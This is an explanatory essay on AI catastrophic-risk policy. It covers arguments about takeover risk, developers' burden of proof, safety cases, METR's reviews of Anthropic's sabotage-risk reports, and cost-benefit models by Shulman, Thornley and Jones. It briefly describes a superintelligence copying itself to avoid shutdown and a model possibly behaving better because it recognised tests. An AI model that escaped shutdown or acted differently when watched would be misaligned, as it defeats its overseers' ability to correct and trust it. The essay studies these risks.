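According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so we should work on those failings instead of studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers who each act sensibly might together produce something dangerous. If that also counts as human frailty, every technological disaster does, and the argument no longer helps us choose what to work on. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying takeovers.

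The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning, and could copy itself elsewhere before anyone turned it off. This won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

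Pinker's checkpoint comes before anyone has built the system, so it avoids that dispute. It requires developers to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that developers would do either, and point out that no leading developer joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. One of the paper's authors works at that institute, but the claim about the pause is easy to check. The failure of these three arguments is not itself evidence that the risk is high.

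### The case for making developers prove safety

In many industries, people who create a danger are expected to show that it is acceptable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, for most AI risks, the experts it surveyed gave primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It compares this with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is most exposed to the danger but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it.

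One reason for this arrangement is that developers have the information. Druzin and colleagues cite Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who dissented when New Zealand tried to revive a case about French nuclear tests. He argued for reversing the burden of proof when damage might be irreversible, because the country causing the threat may hold most of the evidence about it. This is a good argument for making developers produce evidence, but it is much less useful for deciding how strong that evidence must be.

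Another reason is that the people at risk never agreed to bear the risk. A company can reasonably object to a licence requirement based on a disputed theory, but its neighbours can just as reasonably object to being put at risk of death because of the company's disputed belief that its product is safe. If the state owes a justification to the people whose freedom it limits, it seems to owe one to the people it leaves exposed as well. The liberty argument is strongest where the risk to others is small or the restriction would do little to reduce it.

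Druzin and colleagues would apply a standard as strict as the World Charter for Nature's, keeping AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential harms. Yet regulators approve some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, if trials show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

### Whether anyone could make a safety case

A more practical requirement is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. To make one, engineers identify what could go wrong, assess how likely and serious each hazard is, reduce the risks, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They start during design and keep the case up to date until the system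 goes out of use.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could use to justify that a model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one. If neither is true, the developer could argue that the model will behave well even though it could do great harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to make as models improve.

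Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases use the name but not the method. Developers typically build a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" if it only confirms a decision its authors have already made.

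The best evidence about whether a developer can meet the burden of proof comes from outside reviews of Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. The model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have that evidence before release, and a few weeks without a major incident is only weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

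METR's May 2026 review covered the risk that the same model could lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. Part of the evidence in that report was a small survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's report gave evidence for a conclusion that was probably right, but didn't prove it.

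Safety will be harder to demonstrate for more capable models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers demonstrate safety before they proceed, but acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Requiring a full safety case would therefore ban such models for an unknown length of time, while letting developers proceed with the best case they can write would lower the standard of proof to whatever they can manage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that governments would also need enough expertise to check the claims.

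Companies currently set many of these defaults themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its safety policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which it now describes as involving published safety goals and regular risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's oversight trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

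### Measures that both sides accept

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists what they agree on despite expecting very different futures:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
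- Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
- Governments should strengthen protections for whistleblowers, give outside safety researchers legal protection, and hire people who understand AI.
- Nobody should let current AI systems control critical systems such as nuclear weapons on their own.
- Governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

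They also agree that alignment remains unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. These measures are much less burdensome than a ban, so a fairly low probability of catastrophe would justify them, and most would be useful even if that probability were zero. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan said they had not yet seen concrete federal action on the transparency, auditing and research protections.

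Most items on the list require developers to produce evidence, but they leave largely open how strong it must be and what happens by default if it falls short. The joint essay doesn't say what should happen if an auditor reads a developer's safety report and finds it unconvincing. Someone who expects superintelligence within a decade may want the government to stop the release, while Narayanan and Kapoor would ask whether investing in resilience could deal with the danger while restricting liberty less.

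## Government cost-benefit analysis of preventing catastrophe

Regulators use the value of a statistical life in cost-benefit analysis, which compares the monetary value of a measure's benefits with its cost. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to catastrophes caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They conclude that the United States should spend much more on preventing all three kinds of catastrophe, even if it counts only American lives.

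### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley propose a decade of spending, most of it on pandemics. About $176 billion would fund measures in President Biden's 2023 budget, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment. Another $122 billion would pay for a network that monitors wastewater and waterways for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go to reducing nuclear risk, and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, but they assume a cost of $400 billion to be safe.

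They then value the benefit:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a catastrophe this decade | Assumed | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's risk of dying in one | 0.1 × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at a VSL of $7 million | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 | $646 billion |

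The fraction 5/9 comes from the threshold of 5 billion deaths and a world population of under 9 billion. The last step applies a discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts scale down future costs and benefits. They do this because money invested today would grow and people prefer to have good things sooner. At a 7% rate, a dollar of benefit in ten years counts as 51 cents now.

On cautious assumptions, the benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. The $7 million figure was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, and Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and gets the benefit only at the end. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion, more than the cost.

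Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. If they also use the department's main 2021 value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Most of that increase comes from the larger risk reduction, which has the least evidence behind it.

A fall of 0.5 points would be hard to achieve. Shulman and Thornley take their baseline from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk this century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. The package would have to remove about a twentieth of that in the cautious case and more than a quarter in the generous case. On Ord's figures, pandemics and nuclear war account for only about 0.8 points of the risk per decade. Unless the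 package removed most of that, a good part of the 0.5 points would have to come from AI, which gets about 3% of the package's funding. However, Shulman and Thornley consider Ord's pandemic figure too low for their purpose, because it covers only existential catastrophes.

### What the result shows about AI

A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if one of its parts is a waste of money. Here the pandemic measures could pass on their own, without counting any benefit from reducing AI risk. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. Pandemics this bad have struck about once a century, which makes the yearly risk about 1%, so the measures would have to reduce it by a fifth. There is no comparable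 record from which to estimate the risk of an AI disaster.

We can still work out how much the AI spending would have to achieve. On the cautious assumptions, a fall of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, so $10 billion of spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by:

0.1 × 10 / 646 ≈ 0.0015 percentage points

The programme would need to reduce the risk from AI by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies a risk of about 1% per decade, so this is roughly one part in 700 of it. The programme would cost about $30 for each American.

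The required reduction in risk is small, but some people could reasonably deny that the programme would achieve it. Someone who puts the risk from AI this decade below 1 in 65,000 has to conclude that the programme would fall short, because it can't remove more risk than there is. It would also fall short if its research raised the risk by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner.

The $10 billion covers research and work on rules and institutions, but not the cost of slowing AI down. If a restriction cost Americans $1 trillion in lost income, it would need to lower the risk by about 0.15 percentage points to break even, a hundred times the reduction needed to justify the $10 billion. The calculation therefore supports funding safety research much more strongly than it supports pausing development.

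### Why Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations

Earlier writers, including Richard Posner in his 2004 book and Jason Matheny in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), had applied similar reasoning to catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley object to one version of this reasoning, for which they cite Matheny. In this version, an analyst counts the enormous number of people who might live in the future, finds that preventing extinction costs very little per life, and compares that cost with the limits governments use for ordinary life-saving programmes. They argue that if governments funded everything that passed this test, they would spend far more than most citizens would accept.

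Shulman and Thornley write partly for longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. A government that fully adopted the longtermist view might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on any technology with even a tiny risk, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it from office.

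According to Shulman and Thornley, longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best ways to prevent extinction already pass that test. Further measures would also reduce risk by less, because they would overlap with those already in place. For example, if an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread, and then a 10% chance of destroying humanity's prospects, the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25.

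This argument is convincing if the most effective measures are cheap. But if only a long and costly pause could prevent an AI catastrophe, a longtermist government would accept the pause almost regardless of cost, while one that used ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it if people now alive lost too much.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can still give some weight to the future if citizens are willing to pay to protect it. The US Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Similarly, if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

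### Current values and discount rates

The official value of a statistical life has risen since Shulman and Thornley chose their figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026). HHS expects people to pay more for safety as their incomes grow, so its central value rises to $15.6 million by 2035, before discounting.

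Federal guidance on discounting has changed twice in recent years. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out how agencies should analyse regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 version used discount rates of 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the new version lowered the default rate to 2%, dropped the 7% rate, and let the rate for long-term effects fall gradually to 1.1%.

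OMB rescinded that version of Circular A-4 in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. President Trump had ordered the change. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports an objection that the administration skipped legally required peer review. HHS's March 2026 guidance again used discount rates of 3% and 7%.

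A separate document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programmes, which are mainly what Shulman and Thornley propose. OMB's director also revoked the 2023 version of this circular and restored the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OMB publishes new discount rates every year, but these don't apply to cost-benefit analysis of regulations or public investment (OMB, 2026).

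The choice of discount rate matters moderately for a benefit that arrives within ten years. At the current VSL of $14.2 million, a 0.1-point fall in risk is worth $1.3 trillion at 7%, $1.9 trillion at 3% and $2.1 trillion at 2%, all well above $400 billion. The choice matters much more over a century. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today at 2%, but only about $1,150 at 7%. An agency using the higher rate would have little reason to prevent a catastrophe expected late in the century.

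Using a measure from medicine affects the package's result more than changing the discount rate does. Health economists often ask how much a treatment costs per quality-adjusted life year, or year in full health. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 per year of life, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, so the package barely passes. At $50,000, a figure that American researchers often cite, the package as a whole would fail, though the AI programme would still pass if it lowered the risk by about 0.005 points.

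### Foreign lives

American agencies mostly count benefits to Americans. The 2003 guidance has them focus on US citizens and residents and report effects on other countries separately (Hay and Xie 2023, *Circular A-4*). The 2023 version had given them more room to count global effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*.

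Whether a government counts benefits to other countries makes a large difference for a global catastrophe. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives in expectation, fewer than 4% of them American. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that lowers the risk by that much and costs $1 trillion. On their cautious assumptions, the United States should not pay for it alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost should. A country that counts only its own costs and benefits would reject it.

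### How consistently agencies use the method

Shulman and Thornley argue that their proposal merely extends a procedure that American regulators already follow. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies did this analysis badly. But these requirements don't apply to Congress, which would have to approve most of the $400 billion and has no obligation to fund a programme just because its benefits exceed its costs.

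Regulators also apply the method unevenly. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because it was inconsistent with other federal guidance and might look like a way of inflating benefits.

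The EPA has gone further and stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, the agency says it will resume when it is confident enough in its modelling. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty and that the decision goes against the EPA's own guidelines.

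The EPA's decision is a bad sign for anyone who hopes agencies will analyse AI risk this way. Researchers have studied air pollution for decades and can estimate how many people it kills. An agency that considers that evidence too uncertain to convert into dollars would hardly accept a 0.1-point risk reduction taken from a thought experiment.

### Whether the VSL applies to mass death

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, call the value of a statistical life (VSL) a "local measure" because it is based on small risks, and they expect that people would pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. But applying the VSL to everyone in a country can produce a total that the country could never pay. At $14.2 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $4,700 trillion, more than 150 years of current US economic output.

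Martin and Pindyck avoid such totals by converting deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption, which is what people spend on goods and services. They use a VSL of seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, which is about average for published estimates. With a moderate degree of risk aversion, an event that kills a fraction *f* of the population is as bad as everyone losing this share of their consumption:

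1 − 1 / (1 + 7*f*)

Under the formula, an event that kills 5% of people, about the toll of the 1918 flu in Europe and the United States, is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. An event that kills five ninths of humanity is as bad as a fall of about 80%. Multiplying deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL) would instead put the loss from the second event at nearly four times total consumption.

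The two methods differ much less when used to value a small fall in the *probability* of such an event. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, each American's risk of death falls by about 1 in 1,800 over the decade, or roughly 1 in 18,000 a year, which is similar to the risks economists use to estimate the VSL. The benefit is about $2,000 per American, which people might plausibly pay. In the generous case, it is about $24,000 per person, or nearly $100,000 for a family of four, and it is much less clear that families would pay that much.

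The VSL may also be too low for a catastrophe. A worker who accepts a dangerous job expects family and friends to survive, but a global catastrophe would kill most of them too. Shulman and Thornley suggest using a higher value for deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. The EPA and the British Treasury have similarly recommended higher values for cancer deaths, because cancer is a more unpleasant way to die than an accident.

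Martin and Pindyck's other objection is that governments can't evaluate large catastrophes one at a time. Money spent averting one leaves people with less to spend on the next. If a society would give up 30% of its consumption to avert either of two catastrophes, their model implies it would give up less than 51% to avert both. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an earlier draft, Pindyck and Martin (2017) warned that preventing a major pandemic might crowd out a policy against extreme climate change.

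Martin and Pindyck calculate that eliminating the threat of major pandemics would be worth giving up more than 10% of consumption, so neither version of their work is an argument for spending little. Crowding out is also a minor concern for Shulman and Thornley's package, because the package would cost just over 0.1% of American economic output over the decade. It would matter much more for a programme that cost several percent of national income every year.

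## How high the probability must be to justify large spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much a society should spend on reducing AI risk by modeling how the risk falls with spending, whereas Shulman and Thornley assumed a given reduction and asked what it would be worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that under most of the assumptions he tries, the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if it places no value on future generations. He assumes that somebody will build advanced AI; he examined whether anyone should in a separate 2024 model.

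### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity so sharply in response that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP, which he treats as the price they paid for safety. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so he suggests that a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

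He then does a quick calculation using the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that amount is roughly 5% of GDP a year.

Jones gives the pandemic comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and he sees little sign that 4% of GDP was the right amount to lose. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on his paper, Chevalier (2025) adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that pays to prevent extinction also protects countries that pay nothing. The comparison also supports a smaller sum than it first seems to. If a 0.3% risk justified losing 4% of one year's GDP, then a 1% risk would justify losing about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade.

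The $100,000 is what it would be worth to *eliminate* the risk, and nobody knows how to do that. When Jones repeated the calculation in a talk (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026), he noted that it ignores how effective the spending would be. His model is meant to account for this.

### The model

A typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on mitigation and consumes the rest, *c*. After *T* years there is a single chance of extinction. If humanity survives, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which is worth *V*. The probability of extinction falls with spending:

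δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−α*Nx*)

Here δ₀ is the baseline risk and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. The first term is the risk that remains however much people spend. The second term shrinks towards zero as total spending, *Nx*, grows, where *N* is the number of people. How fast it shrinks depends on α.

Nobody can observe α, so Jones derives it from a quantity that is easier to think about. This quantity, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. He sets α*N* equal to −*T* × ln(1 − ξ).

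| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| *T* | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| *V* | Value of remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |

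With the baseline values, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The figure of 180 comes from dividing $10 million by average consumption of about $56,000. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes that if someone's consumption doubles, an additional dollar is worth a quarter as much to them.

The best level of spending satisfies what economists call a first-order condition:

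*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*

The left side is the enjoyment a person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life it might save, discounted to the present by β. People should keep spending until the two sides are equal. If the enjoyment lost with the first dollar is worth more than the safety it buys, they should spend nothing.

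### Jones's results

At a baseline risk of 1%, the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The recommended spending is 8.3% of GDP at a baseline risk of 0.5% and 23.2% at 2%.

Making the spending more effective doesn't always raise the recommended amount. The recommendation falls from 15.8% to 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, because the money reduces the risk so little. It also falls, to 12.5%, if a year's GDP would remove 80%, because a smaller sum is then enough to remove most of the removable risk.

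Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing each value at random from the ranges in the table. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP. The recommendation was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, so only about 2% of runs favored a smaller, nonzero amount. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, but the recommendation was still zero in 13% of runs.

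These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose and on his treating every value within a range as equally likely, so the 65% is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP would be wise. The 8.1% average is not quite a recommendation either. A government has to pick one budget without knowing which set of values is true, so it should choose the budget with the highest average benefit, which can differ from the average of the budgets that are best under each set of values.

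### Where the threshold lies

Jones derives a simple test for when to spend nothing. It is best to spend nothing if:

ξ × *T* × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) here is the most that people would give up, in years of GDP, to remove all of the removable risk. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones cuts the 180 years of consumption by a quarter and discounts the rest, which leaves about 120. If the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, WTP is 0.01 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP. The test then gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

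Since willingness to pay is proportional to the baseline risk, the result drops below 1 when the risk is under about 0.33%. The test approximates −ln(1 − ξ) as ξ, but ξ is too low an estimate when it is as large as a half. With the exact logarithm, the threshold is about 0.24%.

However, both thresholds are too low because the calculation mixes two units of time. Jones sets income for the whole ten-year period equal to 1, so a year's GDP is a tenth of a unit, but he measures the value of life in years of consumption. He therefore counts ten years of sacrifice as costing only one year's income.

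The mistake is easiest to see in the main result, where spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. By Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP. This spending removes two thirds of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, so people would be paying nearly four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

With both sides measured in years, *T* drops out of the test and the baseline threshold rises from 0.24% to 2.4%. Each result for a ten-year period then applies to a risk ten times as high. Spending 8.3% of GDP is right for a 5% risk rather than a 0.5% risk, and spending 15.8% is right for a 10% risk. Far fewer of the 10 million runs would justify any spending.

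The threshold also moves a long way when the assumptions about effectiveness change:

| Removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Share of risk that is removable | Threshold in Jones's equations | Threshold with consistent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.8% | 78% |

The probability of catastrophe needed to justify large spending depends on how far spending can reduce the risk. With consistent units, someone who accepts the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey should support spending 8.3% of GDP a year on the baseline assumptions, but nothing if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should support spending nothing on the baseline assumptions, but about 1.4% of GDP a year if spending a year's GDP would remove 90% of the removable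 risk.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb's 2002 work on computer security showed that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. Jones's risk formula implies the same limit. At a 1% baseline risk, the removable part of the expected loss is 0.6 years of GDP, so people should spend at most about 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2% of GDP a year for a decade, however effective the spending is.

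That rules out spending 15.8% of GDP, but not Jones's headline figure of 1%. If the risk is 1%, spending 1% of GDP a year is about right if spending a full year's GDP would remove 87% of the removable risk. With Jones's baseline effectiveness, spending 1% of GDP a year is about right for a risk of 2.6%, which is below many published estimates.

### The value of surviving

The threshold also depends on what people think they would lose. If they care about one future generation as large as the present one, Jones finds that the value of survival triples and the corrected threshold falls from 2.4% to 0.8%. An earlier danger lowers the threshold by less. Jones argues in a 2026 paper that AI's benefits may arrive slowly while its harms arrive fast. If the danger is five years away instead of ten, people have more years of life to lose, and the threshold falls to about 1.9%.

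The probability of an AI catastrophe must be higher to justify large spending if humanity also faces other extinction risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that extinction risk acts like a discount rate, since people have less reason to invest in a future that may not come. They conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. This holds for risks that the spending can't remove. If other causes had a 5% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity could expect to survive only about 16 of the next 30 years, so saving those 30 years from AI would be worth roughly half as much. But a higher risk that the spending can remove makes the spending more attractive, as in Jones's model.

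*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a separate model and finds that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay large amounts to reduce even a low risk of extinction. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to build AI that could replace all human labour. This result independently supports placing a high value on survival, but it doesn't show whether anyone can reduce the risk.

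*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have. Someone persuaded by this should lower δ₀. The objection doesn't affect the risk from people misusing AI, which Jones also counts.

### How effective the spending would be

Jones has no data behind φ or ξ, and in a July 2025 talk he listed the evidence on how well mitigation works as an open question. This leaves him free to use very different values in his rough calculations. In the paper, he supposes that raising spending by 1% lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its existing level. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1% risk and by 180 gives 1.8% of GDP. In the talk, he assumed that spending was ten times as effective and the risk a tenth as large, and got 1.8% again.

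Spending reduces risk much more in the full model than in the paper's rough calculation. At the recommended level of spending, a 1% increase lowers the risk by 0.275% of its existing level, which is 27 times the effect in the rough calculation. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes that the rough calculation suggests spending about $1,000 per person, while the full model suggests 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000.

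Later work has made the models more detailed but has not supplied the missing measurement. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services. This is a far better return than in Jones's baseline, where spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

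Gan based these figures on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Like Jones's, they are estimates, not measurements. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), shows how much depends on them. It considers a regulator who promises to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe to about 1% and to delay no advance in AI by more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy would let the regulator keep both promises.

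A smaller programme can be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. Jones now emphasises that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. At $10 million per American life, that sum breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 33,000. In Jones's baseline, the first $100 billion lowers the risk by only about 0.0012 points, which is too little to break even. But that figure comes from a guess about what $30 trillion would achieve. The first $100 billion could pay for the most promising work, which would need to be only about 2.6 times as effective as the baseline implies to break even.

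### Whether the money could be spent well

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. Lashkari noted in 2025 that *all* investment in AI was about 1% of American GDP. Universities and companies could hardly train enough safety researchers within a few years to use a similar sum well.

Money can buy computing power faster than it can train researchers, and some of the cost might not be for research. Most of the cost of Covid-19 was lost output, and slowing AI down, which Jones suggests as one possible strategy, could also reduce output. Lashkari objects that this strategy blurs the distinction between mitigation and AI development, which Jones's model depends on. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI, and for those proposals *x* has to include the cost of delay.

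Jones's formula also assumes that spending never raises the risk, since δ(*x*) can only fall. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing developers in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that giving each company more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, and can raise or lower the risk depending on market size. A safety subsidy might therefore do harm if it freed a company's own money for the race. Jones suggests taxing the chips used to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research, which would at least make racing more expensive.

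Chevalier finds Jones's main conclusion hard to dispute, but warns that if the United States acted alone, other countries could rely on its safety research without paying for it. If the United States instead slowed its own developers, some of those countries might take more risks to get ahead. In the model, this would make φ smaller, because American spending would not affect part of the danger.

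## Fat-tailed risk in climate economics and its application to AI

Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, treat a catastrophe as a loss of roughly known size. In his work on climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found that when nobody can say how large the loss might be, cost-benefit analysis may put no limit on what people should pay for protection.

### Thin and fat tails

A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of an outcome falls at least exponentially as the outcome becomes more extreme, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. Adult height has a thin tail, so nobody is twice as tall as average. Earthquake damage has a fat tail, so the worst earthquake on record can do many times more damage than a typical large earthquake.

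A thin tail can become fat when people have to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, and three people know its average. One also knows its standard deviation. The other two have to estimate it, one from nine past observations and the other from three. In the table, one unit is the known or estimated standard deviation.

| Chance of a result at least this far below average | Spread known | Nine observations | Three observations |
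|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2.3% | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| 5 units | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 130 |
| 10 units | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 940 |

Having only nine observations barely changes the chance of an ordinary bad result, but makes a 5-unit disaster more than a thousand times as likely. This is because the true spread might be much larger than the estimate, and results that look almost impossible would then be fairly common. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the normal distribution's.

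### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, combined this fact with a standard assumption about how much people value consumption. He called the result the dismal theorem. It has three steps:

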